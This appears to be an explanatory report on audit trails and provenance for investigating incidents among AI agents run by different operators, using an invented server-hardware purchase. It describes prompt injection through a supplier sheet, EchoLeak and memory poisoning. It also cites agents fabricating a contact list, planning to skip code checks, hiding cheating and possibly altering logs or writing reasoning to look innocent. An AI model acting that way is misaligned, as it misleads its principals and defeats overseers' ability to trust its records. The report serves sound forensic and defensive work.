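# Provenance and audit trails for investigating incidents among AI agents run by different operators

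## How agents of separate operators come to cause harm together

An AI agent is a software system, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on other systems, for example by sending messages, editing files or placing orders. Agents run by different organisations are beginning to interact. If such an interaction ends in a loss, an investigator can work from two kinds of record. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what an agent received, did and was permitted to do. Provenance is a record of where a piece of data, an instruction or an action came from and what it passed through. Both are hard to assemble across organisations because each party keeps only its own part of the records, has little reason to trust the others' parts, and may itself have caused the loss.

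Interaction between agents of different operators is still new. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, found from what companies said in mid-2026 that few firms deliberately connected their agents to one another even in-house, and that outward-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks and tight limits. In procurement, agents from the vendor Pactum negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, but a human still represents the supplier. Consumers' own agents have started to use customer-service portals that companies built for people. Documented harm is even rarer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on incident reporting that draws on 23 experts, finds a large academic literature on attacks against AI systems and agents but few recorded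 cases in operation, although it does mention recent incidents in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems without permission.

### What an agent consists of, and who records it

The model on its own only turns text into text. The harness, which is the software around the model, makes it an agent by assembling its input, carrying out the tool calls it writes and returning the results. Tools are outside functions the agent can call, such as a web search or a payment service. Memory is whatever the harness stores and later feeds back to the model. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats.

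In this loop, the instructions of the agent's owner, a message from a stranger's agent and the contents of a web page can all reach the model in the same form, as text in a single input. Reid and colleagues note that developers do not generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes an architecture for recording what agents do, cites work in which content still measurably influenced agents even when it was labelled as untrusted.

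A single transaction leaves traces with several parties. The operator is the organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for its configuration; legal texts usually call it the deployer. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and need not be the operator. The model provider supplies the model and may hold its own logs of inputs and outputs. Tool providers can log the requests they receive, and a platform where agents interact can log the traffic that passes through it.

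Operators' views of an incident overlap only in part. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, observe that a deployer can generally see all of its agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only what concerns its own service. The deployer could in principle see every input too, since it runs the system, but it may choose not to collect or store inputs to protect users' privacy. A gap in an operator's log therefore doesn't prove bad faith. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the information an investigator needs into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Some of this information may be available only to developers and deployers. An outsider who reports an incident cannot include details of the system's design or the model's written reasoning because they have not seen them.

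### Harm that arises between agents

Reid and colleagues use the term "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a structured request, a message in plain English or a file that both agents can open. Once a link exists, each agent's behaviour depends partly on the other's, and the two can fail in ways that a test of either agent alone would miss.

Some of these failures begin when two agents exchange well-formed messages but their organisations define a field, such as "deadline" or "authorised", differently. Each agent acts on its own organisation's definition, and there may be no error in either log.

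Harm can also spread from agent to agent when an attacker plants instructions in text that agents are likely to read. An agent that follows the instructions may pass them on to the agents it deals with. Reid and colleagues report that a risk assessment by Riegler and Gautam documented 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They add that each affected organisation would notice only a small local oddity, such as an unexpected request or a strangely worded action from a downstream agent.

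Agents can also cause harm together without an attacker. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage runs with models from several companies. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that no list existed, and every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find. The sequence was fairly easy to piece together because it all happened in one environment under one organisation. If each agent had belonged to a different company, one company could have held the trace of o3 inventing the list and another the trace of Sonnet creating the file, with nobody holding both.

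An incident may also have no decisive step. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions. They hold that an investigator can attribute such harm only to the participating agents as a group.

### Three levels of common governance

How much of the record an investigator can obtain depends on the governance shared by the organisations involved. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

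Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system, so an investigator with that organisation's authority can demand each agent's log, configuration and permission history. The investigation can still fail if the logs are incomplete or too tangled to pick out the decisive step, or if several people's agents acted through one shared account and nobody can tell who authorised an action. Some logs may also be beyond the organisation's reach because an outside vendor runs the agent or its model and holds them. Reid and colleagues still count the two companies as jointly deploying one agent in that case.

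Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment whose rules they have all accepted. The framework combines an agreement, which covers matters such as obligations, liability and disputes, with infrastructure such as common message formats and a shared identity system. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. An online marketplace with terms of participation is an example of federated governance. A member's investigators can read all of their own organisation's records, but for other records they depend on what the agreement obliges the marketplace and the other members to hand over.

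In open environments, agents meet without a shared framework, and the investigator can count on little beyond the organisation's own logs and public information. The investigator may not even be able to identify the other side. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to the agents they host, but nobody issues them to agents run on private machines. Security researchers who examined Moltbook could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

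An organisation can also move from one level to another without deciding to. A firm that builds a service agent for human customers controls every agent in the system until a customer connects their own. The system then includes an agent that the firm does not govern and may not know about.

Reid and colleagues describe a failure at the federated level that they call the broken attribution chain, in which agents from different organisations interact and nobody can join the records needed to reconstruct events across the boundary between them. This can happen even when each organisation logs its own agents well, because the information is spread over several agents and because logs, identities and monitoring stop at each organisation's edge and do not fit together by default. Pustozerova and colleagues mention technical mismatches that add to the problem, including delays, inconsistent clocks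 and data that differ between systems.

Reid and colleagues attribute the broken chain to missing infrastructure, which a shared framework can now supply, for instance through a common log. Sardianos and colleagues see a deeper problem because they assume that the suspects write the record. A party that controls part of the logging can omit, reorder or invent entries, and an agent may act in the expectation that someone will later reconstruct its conduct. If that assumption is right, joining the logs is necessary but not enough to establish what happened. It seems the safer assumption in a dispute over money, where at least one side gains from a false account, even if most gaps turn out to be innocent.

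*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) follows one scenario through the phases of an investigation to show that the same incident supports different conclusions depending on how much of the system the investigator can see. In a dispute between two operators, each side's investigator typically has inside access to one agent but sees only the other's messages, so two competent investigators could in good faith blame different agents.

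### An invented purchase

The following incident is invented, but it adapts an example from Reid and colleagues in which a company buys server hardware through an agent on an online marketplace. In their version, the company authorises the agent to spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its permission system. The agent, which checked its authority only once, at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

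The invented version keeps all of that and adds some complications. The buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent, and the order comes to $18,400. The supplier's agent accepts the order at almost the same moment as the buyer lowers the limit, so it is unclear which came first. The supplier's product sheet contains an instruction for purchasing agents to treat their spending limits as waived. The marketplace also runs its own agent, which resubmits stalled orders.

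Each party then looks at its own log and finds nothing out of the ordinary.

| Party in the invented purchase | What its own log contains | What it cannot see there |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | A successful check against the $20,000 limit, a negotiation, an order for $18,400; in a separate system, a routine change of the limit | Whether the marketplace's agent resubmitted the order |
| Supplier | A product sheet, an offer, an acceptance | The buyer's limit, old or new, and what the buyer's agent made of the sheet |
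| Marketplace | Messages between the two agents, the order, the usual activity of its resubmitting agent | The buyer's limit, and how either agent arrived at its messages |
| Model providers | The models' inputs and outputs, if the providers kept them | What the buyer had authorised, and whether an order took effect |

The buyer's side is the most misleading because each entry looks normal on its own. The agent had checked a limit, and $18,400 was within it. Lowering a limit is a routine edit for whoever administers the permission system. The $8,400 excess appears only when someone compares the two entries, and even that comparison proves little until the order of events is certain.

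The purchase also shows how an audit trail differs from provenance. Suppose the buyer's audit trail records that the agent opened the product sheet and later placed the order. If the agent's working notes contain the statement that limits no longer apply, this sequence does not reveal whether the statement came from the buyer's finance department or from the supplier. Provenance would reveal its source. Sardianos and colleagues propose that a component outside the agent should label each piece of text with its source as it enters, in a form that nobody can change afterwards. Reid and colleagues describe taint tracing, an established technique in which such a label travels with the data through every later stage. A label can show that the supplier's sentence reached the model, but not that it influenced the agent, which may have ignored it and relied on the old limit. A label on the product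 sheet also would not help establish whether the buyer lowered the limit before or after the acceptance.

Whether the purchase counts as an incident depends on how it ends. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential danger. Pustozerova and colleagues use "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm but did not. By these definitions, the product sheet is a hazard as soon as the supplier publishes it, even if no agent reads it. If the buyer has to pay for hardware it had no authority to order, the purchase is an incident, because the OECD's list of harms includes harm to property. If an employee spots the order and the supplier agrees to cancel it before anyone loses money, the purchase is a near miss.

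The difference between a near miss and actual harm matters less to an investigator than it might seem, because the same faults cause both and the same records would reveal them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries, accordingly treats as a deliberate design choice how far a risk must have materialised before anyone reports it. Most near misses among agents do not become public. Public databases of AI incidents capture harms only once they are public, Reid and colleagues note, and companies that discover a failure internally have a reputational reason not to disclose it.

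## The questions an investigation must answer

Suppose the buyer in the invented purchase complains that the supplier tricked its agent into placing the $18,400 order. The buyer is claiming that the supplier's sentence about spending limits reached the agent, that the agent would not have placed the order without it, and that the supplier should bear the loss. An investigator could confirm the first claim and reject the other two. Sardianos and colleagues call the three questions reconstruction (what happened), causal attribution (what caused it) and accountability (who is answerable), and they say current practice conflates them.

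### What happened, what caused it and who is answerable

Investigators can reconstruct what happened from records that are complete and unaltered. A causal claim also depends on what the agent would have done without the product sheet, which no log contains. Investigators have to estimate this, for example by counterfactual replay, in which they rerun the recorded episode with one element removed to see whether the harm still occurs. Accountability depends on further questions, such as who could have foreseen the loss and who could have prevented it.

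Sardianos and colleagues therefore require more evidence for each successive kind of claim. An account based only on the order of events is good only for forming hypotheses. To describe what was on record or recommend repairs, an investigator needs a log with proof that no entry is altered or missing. To make a claim about cause, the investigator also needs a counterfactual test with a stated margin of error. Before the investigator names a principal, independent recorders in separately controlled systems must corroborate the finding. The buyer's own log, however well protected, could show that the buyer's agent opened the product sheet and then placed an order, but it could not support an accusation against the supplier.

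Sardianos and colleagues expect most investigations to produce only a reliable description, and they warn that naming a culprit from one leads to confident mistakes. Their scheme is part of an architecture that nobody has built yet, and it is not a legal test. A court cannot stop at a description, because it has to decide a dispute on whatever evidence the parties bring.

Establishing what caused an incident does not settle how much responsibility each agent or operator bears. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) tested formal definitions of cause in simulations of a card game, Goofspiel. A standard definition often violated two properties that the paper argues a definition should have. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%,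 depending on the method of calculation. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares ways of dividing blame and concludes that no single one is best, because desirable properties conflict. It also notes that one can judge agents by the outcomes of their behaviour or by whether they followed the rules. In the invented purchase, the buyer's agent might do badly if judged by outcomes but well if judged by the rules, provided the old limit still applied when it committed to the order.

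Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) argue in *FALC*, a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave over their lives, that investigators can attribute an AI system's malicious action to a person only if they know what caused it. The researchers expect this to matter more as systems become more autonomous, because an action then no longer follows directly from one user's input.

### From general questions to specific ones

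To know which records to fetch, an investigator needs more specific questions than who did what, and when. Staeves and colleagues match narrower technical questions with the traces that could answer them. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, let it carry out tasks and compared copies of the disk from before and after each one. They grouped the traces by what the agent was and could do, what information it had, what its user asked and saw, and what it did. OpenClaw runs under a single user's control, so an incident between operators raises further questions about the boundary between them.

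An investigator has to establish which agent acted and for whom. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by a Capital One engineer, argues that the answer must cover the agent's owner, whoever approved the agent, and the identity it used, as well as the model. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an agent may act with a user's own permissions or under a separate identity with different ones. If agents pass work to one another, the investigator must also trace the delegation chain, which is the sequence of grants of authority from a principal, through one or more agents, to an action. Logs can mislabel who gave an instruction. For example, when OpenClaw hands part of a task to a subordinate agent, the subordinate's transcript marks the main agent's instruction as coming from the user.

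An investigation must establish what the agent had been told and had read, because the same request can lead to different actions as the agent's memory and files change. OpenClaw does not keep the complete input its model received, so Gruber and Hilgert could only approximate it. They could use transcripts to recover changes the agent made to its files with its own tools, but not changes a user made directly. Goli proposes that the record also include where outside material came from, when the agent retrieved it and whether it entered the agent's memory, where it could affect later decisions.

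The agent's permissions when the incident occurred may differ from those in its documentation. Goli notes that a policy of minimal permissions does not prove that the agent had minimal permissions at the time. Goli recommends that a separate policy layer, not the model, decide whether to allow an action and record the decision with the version of the policy in force. In the invented purchase, the investigator has to establish which limit was in force when the supplier accepted and whether the agent believed any limit applied.

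At each boundary between operators, the investigator has to find out which message crossed it and in what form. Pustozerova and colleagues mention two weaknesses in the protocols that agents use to communicate: it can be unclear who has authority to instruct whom, and instructions can be hard to tell apart from data. For the supplier's product sheet, the investigator therefore needs the text itself, not just a log entry stating that a document arrived.

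It can be surprisingly hard to tell whether a human approved an action. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that a log may record only that someone clicked a certain region of a web page, not that they clicked the "approve" button. Investigators also need to know what the person could see. OpenClaw stores reasoning and details of tool calls that users of some models never see, so the stored transcript does not prove what the user knew. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy an agent exercised. For example, an operator might let an agent place orders without approval, but an employee may still have checked the order under investigation.

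An investigator cannot wait until the other questions are settled to ask who else was affected and whether the harm is still spreading. Other companies' purchasing agents may be opening the same product sheet while the investigator is still studying the first order. Goli contrasts two real cases. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but monitoring picked up unusual traffic and staff contained the incident within an hour. In the other, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

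With enough of these answers, the investigator can trace an action back to its origin. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent initiated itself, and those whose origin remains unclear. They treat this step as interpretation because it recovers no new evidence. The categories suit a personal assistant, but none clearly covers an instruction from another operator, such as the supplier's sentence if the agent followed it.

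### Causes in the system, the context and the agent's behaviour

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* provides a framework for working out why an agent acted as it did. Drawing on accident investigation, it treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, and it sorts those causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from an agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the human or AI feedback used in training, the learning method, the harness, and the developer's standing instructions to the model. Contextual factors are specific to one use. The user may have described the task vaguely, a tool may have been unavailable or too powerful, or a web page may have contained false information or planted instructions.

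Cognitive errors arise from system and contextual factors and are the closest to the harm. The framework divides them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. In its example, a coding assistant has to add payments to a web application. The assistant might overlook part of the existing code and plan to rebuild it, or fail to grasp that a subscription requires recurring billing. It might decide to write its own form for card details although a safer ready-made one exists, or write the right code but leave out error handling. The word "cognitive" describes only visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that agents think as humans do.

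In the invented purchase, a harness that checks the spending limit only once is a system factor. The supplier's sentence and the change in the spending limit during the negotiation are contextual factors. If the agent mistook the sentence for permission from its own principal, that is an error of understanding. Sorting causes this way also helps identify who could prevent a repeat. The buyer can change its harness, the supplier can correct the sheet, and the marketplace can screen what suppliers publish.

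*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that the categories can overlap. For instance, the goal used to train an agent is part of the system but also encodes the task. The categories are even harder to separate when an incident involves different operators, because one agent's error can become part of the next agent's context. The investigator then has to repeat the analysis for each agent, with a different operator holding the evidence each time. An incident can also happen without any error. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* lists as a possible cause a model that works as it should and still produces a harmful output without any attack.

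The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the model behind Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public advisories gave enough detail to identify a likely factor in each category: the harness neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output, an attacker could place a malicious request in an inbox, and the model complied.

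They were not enough to explain any of these in detail. The design of the harness was not public, so outsiders could not fully determine its limitations. It was also unclear what an email had to contain to trigger the failure. Above all, nobody outside could tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that to settle such points, investigators would need logs with the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs; the model's written reasoning; and documentation of Copilot's defences and the fix. These records would also help them judge whether the fix was adequate.

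The question about the model might remain open even then. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrived at an action. Gruber and Hilgert also found that providers of some leading models return only summaries of the reasoning, so even an operator that hands over everything it has may not have the full text.

### Who holds the answers in the invented purchase

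Each party to the invented purchase, and each model provider, can block part of the investigation by refusing to disclose its records.

| Question about the invented purchase | Record that answers it | Party that holds it | What stays unknown if that party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent submitted the order that took effect? | Order entries and the log of the resubmitting agent | Marketplace | Whether the marketplace's agent sent the order again |
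| What had the buyer's agent read? | The model's inputs, including the product sheet | Buyer, perhaps also its model provider | Whether the sentence about limits reached the model |
| Which spending limit applied at the moment of acceptance? | Change history of the permission system | Buyer | Whether the limit was still $20,000 or already $10,000 |
| When did the supplier accept? | Log of the supplier's agent | Supplier | When its agent issued the acceptance, as opposed to when the marketplace passed it on |
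| Did each message arrive as its sender wrote it? | The marketplace's copy of the messages | Marketplace | Whose copy is accurate, if the buyer's and the supplier's differ |
| Did a person approve the order? | Approval entry and what the screen displayed | Buyer | Whether an employee saw the order, and in how much detail |
| How did the sentence get into the product sheet? | Edit history and the supplier's internal messages | Supplier | Whether the supplier wrote it on purpose, copied it carelessly or fell victim to tampering |
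| Which other buyers are at risk? | Access log of the sheet and later orders | Marketplace | How many other agents have opened the sheet, and whether the harm is spreading |
| Would the agent have ordered without the sentence? | Exact model version and settings, for a replay | Model provider and buyer | Whether the sentence caused the order |

A refusal to share records does the most damage when the refusing party holds the only copy. The messages exist in several copies, but only the buyer has the change history of the limit, so others have little reason to accept that the limit was $10,000 unless the buyer shares that history. Staeves and colleagues note that if investigators cannot access the model, usage and billing records may be the only evidence left. Those records could help show when the buyer's agent called the model, but probably not why it placed the order.

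An investigator may be more confident in some answers than in others. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses a running scenario in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. In its incident report, the firm expresses high confidence in the model provider's finding that poisoned training examples were responsible, medium confidence in its own account of how the harm passed through its systems, and low confidence in outsiders' observations, because the model had changed in the meantime. The answers in the table would each need a confidence rating too.

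### How the purpose changes the questions

The answers an investigator needs depend on the investigation's purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the precise goal of incident reporting remains undefined. They mention documentation, reproducing an incident, audits, liability, identifying new attackers and providing evidence for legal proceedings.

Repair often requires the least information. The buyer can prevent another such order by making its agent recheck the limit just before it commits. That fix requires knowing that the agent checked only once, but not what effect the supplier's sentence had.

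An investigation meant for learning must look beyond the technical fault and produce findings that others can compare with their own incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points to a classification from aviation that covers unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision and organisational influence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, also treats aviation as the model, because aviation investigators almost always examine the maintenance schedules, training and communication failures behind a technical fault. In the invented purchase, they would want to know why an employee could lower the limit without anyone pausing the negotiation, and would have less need to know the companies' names.

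Deciding liability requires the names of those involved. The parties also need to know what authority the agent had at the moment of acceptance, how large the loss was, and who could have foreseen and prevented it. Some of this can be established without analysing the model. Staeves and colleagues list policies, design documents, audits and test results among the records that bear on accountability, and they judge that investigators can obtain and analyse these with established methods. They judge that working out a model's intended purpose from the model itself requires new methods.

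Prosecutors usually also ask about intent. Staeves and colleagues caution that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. A prosecutor investigating the supplier would therefore look at who edited the product sheet and what the supplier's staff wrote to one another. The evidence must also meet the court's rules. Pustozerova and colleagues note that reports on security incidents need more information about the attacker than reports on other failures do.

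The same paper suggests that an investigation may not always end in one agreed account. It argues that incidents occur where humans and agents interact, and that there may be no single truth of what happened but different "realities". It adds that the complexity of agents and their psychological and cultural interplay with users will probably make these realities diverge more.

This view is more convincing for some questions than for others. In the hypothetical purchase, the buyer may describe an unauthorized order, the supplier a valid sale to an agent that had passed its limit check, and the marketplace a routine transaction. They could agree on every log entry and still disagree about which event mattered and who should pay. But whether the buyer lowered the limit before the supplier accepted has one answer, although the surviving records may not reveal it. An investigator can allow for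 both kinds of question by recording each party's account separately and marking where the accounts differ about facts and where they differ only about what the facts mean.

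## What each operator has to record

An investigator can obtain only the records that somebody chose to make before the incident. A list of outcomes, such as completed orders, is not enough. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues) makes this point about tests of agents, where a dangerous action can appear in the log but not in the pass-or-fail score.

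Sardianos and colleagues propose that operators capture evidence at five points: when an agent calls its model, calls a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. They chose these points because an agent cannot avoid them and still do its work. They have not built their design, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) and *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describe working, tested recorders that cover parts of it.

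### The five capture points

All three designs keep the recorder outside the agent's control. Shah and Kathrotia reason that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent may alter its logs to hide what it did. The recorder can be part of the harness or a separate layer that the agents' traffic has to pass through, like the "agent mesh" that Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose in *Agent-Native Applications*. Neither arrangement protects the record from the operator. Shah and Kathrotia exclude dishonest operators from their threat model, whereas Sardianos and colleagues want recorders that sign their entries with keys in protected hardware.

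At each model call, the recorder saves the complete input, with the source of each part, and the complete output. A log of the conversation is not enough, because the harness assembles each input from instructions, tool results, stored memories and summaries of earlier turns. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that manipulated text may be in the input only briefly and leave no trace. When the input grows too long, many harnesses replace older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set. The buyer's agent in the invented purchase negotiated for several days, so a summary could have dropped the spending limit. The agent might then have overspent even if it had never opened the product sheet, and only a copy of the actual input would show that the limit was missing.

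The recorder also has to supply the source labels. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a single planted line defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on the origin stated in the text itself. Tying each result to the tool call that fetched it fixed this weakness.

For each tool call, Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran, together with the result. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds the tool's version, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Without these details, an investigator may be unable to tell a faulty tool from a poor choice of tool or a wrong argument. The agent's own report that an order went through is weak evidence, because the agent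 may have misread the response. The recorder should also count how often the agent has used each approval. Shah and Kathrotia note that agents that retry a step or resume after a crash can carry out one approved action several times. This could happen in the invented purchase, because the marketplace's agent resubmits stalled orders.

The record of a message between agents needs the full text, the sender, the recipient and the protocol version. Without the text, an investigator may see that an agent changed its behavior but not what prompted the change. The agent should not choose which messages to record, because a harmful instruction can look harmless or arrive through an intermediary. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the recorder to capture every message.

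Information stored in an agent's memory can affect its behavior weeks later. In an experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions planted there and recalled them later on other websites, bypassing permission checks. Without a record of the memory write, the instructions would have looked like something the agent already knew. A useful record of a write contains the text, its source, the component that wrote it and the result of any check on it. The memory system may not preserve the source by itself. When such systems merge entries, they can keep a claim but drop the restrictions on its use, which happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model that one study tested. Pustozerova and colleagues want operators to record memory reads as well as writes. They consider a version number sufficient for data that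 the agent cannot change, but say the operator has to keep the contents of any memory the agent can write to.

When an agent delegates a task, the recorder notes the task, the data and permissions passed with it, and the result. Bindschaedler and colleagues also include a hash of the entry in the requesting agent's log that led to the request, so an investigator can trace the request between the two logs. Without a delegation record, the second agent's action has no visible origin or, as in OpenClaw's transcripts, a misleading one. The second agent cannot correct the error because it has only the information the first one passed on. A delegation entry records a claim of authority, but further evidence is needed to prove that claim.

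Recording at the five points misses some events. Shah and Kathrotia also record rollbacks, in which the harness undoes recent steps. A model server can keep a working copy of text it has already processed, and that copy may survive a rollback. In one study, such copies changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. An investigator with every input and output would still not find the cause. Actions that bypass every recorded channel also leave no entry. Sardianos and colleagues suggest that before deployment, each operator publish a signed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not record. An investigator could then tell whether a record has gone missing or never existed.

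### Settings, autonomy and a sample entry

An investigator who wants to rerun an episode also needs the exact model version and the sampling settings. These include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and the seed, a number that makes those random choices repeatable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping a change log for each model version, since an update may have introduced the fault. Sardianos and colleagues propose saving every tool response so that a rerun can use the saved responses instead of, for instance, placing a second real order. An operator that uses a model through a provider's service may not be able to supply all of this, because the service may not reveal the seed and the provider may change the model without notice.

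The configuration record can state how much autonomy the operator intended the agent to have, but the entries have to show how much the agent exercised. Pustozerova and colleagues note that autonomy can vary with the type of action, the tool and the stage of the task, so one rating for the whole agent would be too coarse. They consider how to document autonomy an unsolved question. An entry can at least state whether the rules required a person to approve the action and whether anyone did.

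The entry below is invented, as is the purchase. It combines fields from these proposals and records the moment the buyer's agent submits the order.

| Field | Content of the invented entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Tool call, step 212 of the negotiation |
| Time | 14:03:07.412 UTC by the buyer's clock |
| Agent and principal | Purchasing agent 3, for the buyer |
| Action the model proposed | Place an order for server hardware at $18,400 |
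| Command that ran | Same items and price, with the marketplace's request number |
| Permission check | Limit of $20,000, checked on the first day; no check at this step |
| Human approval | Not required below the limit; none given |
| Earlier uses of this permission | 0 |
| Parts of the model's input | Buyer's instructions (trusted); supplier's product sheet (untrusted); agent's working notes; 14 messages; a hash and a storage location for each |
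| Model | Exact version; temperature 0.2; seed not available from the provider |
| Tool | Marketplace ordering tool, version 4.1; cart full before the call, empty after it |
| Result | Order received, awaiting the supplier |
| Previous entry | Hash of step 211 |

This entry shows that the limit the agent relied on was several days old and that the supplier's product sheet was in the model's input. An ordinary order log would lack both facts. The entry does not show whether the buyer had already lowered the limit by 14:03 or when the supplier accepted.

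The entry is short because the full texts are in separate storage. Shah and Kathrotia use this arrangement, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. Separate storage also lets an operator hand over the product sheet without opening its whole archive. A web link to the sheet can't replace a stored copy because the supplier can edit the page.

### What reasoning text can prove

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and researchers disagree about whether operators should keep it. Pustozerova and colleagues want to save all of it, partly because some attacks target the reasoning itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may prohibit logging it. Sardianos and colleagues keep it in the record but never infer a cause from it. Their approach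 seems the most useful for an investigation because it preserves reasoning that couldn't be recovered if it were deleted, and investigators can still test whether that reasoning is misleading.

An agent's written reasoning can be an excellent clue. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions a test by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the automated checks on its code. But the written reasoning may also leave out what actually drove an action. Sardianos and colleagues are cautious partly because Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models' explanations can be unfaithful to what determined their answers. The models in that study are now old, so it shows that the mismatch can occur but is weak evidence of how often it occurs in current agents.

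Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Korbak and colleagues (2025) describe the chance to monitor models through their reasoning as fragile. To judge how far to trust its agent's reasoning, an operator would therefore need to know how the provider trained the model, which providers rarely publish in detail. An agent that expects an investigation might also write reasoning that makes it look innocent.

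Suppose the buyer's agent wrote, just before it ordered, that the supplier had waived the limit. This would be strong evidence that the supplier's sentence reached the model, because the agent had no other apparent source for the idea. Investigators would still need counterfactual replay to find out whether the sentence changed the outcome, as they would if the agent's reasoning had not mentioned it.

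### Common formats for agents' logs

Investigators can search logs much more precisely if the entries have named fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an incident and looked for the moment a safety rule evaluated an action. A keyword search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant entry. When an investigation spans several operators, named fields help most if all the operators use the same names.

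The main candidate for a shared vocabulary is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. It represents each operation as a "span", a record with a start and an end, and its conventions for generative AI define names for things such as model calls, tool calls and token counts. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* had the status "Development", so the names could still change.

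OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed often. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, and version 1.41 added workflows and reasoning tokens. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository, and the old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now holds only a notice of the move. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

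OpenTelemetry advised developers whose software used version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions to keep producing the old format by default. An investigator may therefore find the same fact stored under different names in two operators' logs, even though both follow the conventions. Each log should state the version it follows.

A bigger drawback is that the conventions omit much of what an investigation needs. Shah and Kathrotia find that the conventions cover times, the roles of components and identifiers for tool calls, but not how far a source can be trusted, which constraints a summary dropped, where a memory came from or how often an agent used an approval. To measure the effect of these omissions, they ran 240 simulated tasks and planted a fault in half.

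| What the log contained | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faulty runs in which the right step was identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All fields proposed by Shah and Kathrotia | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

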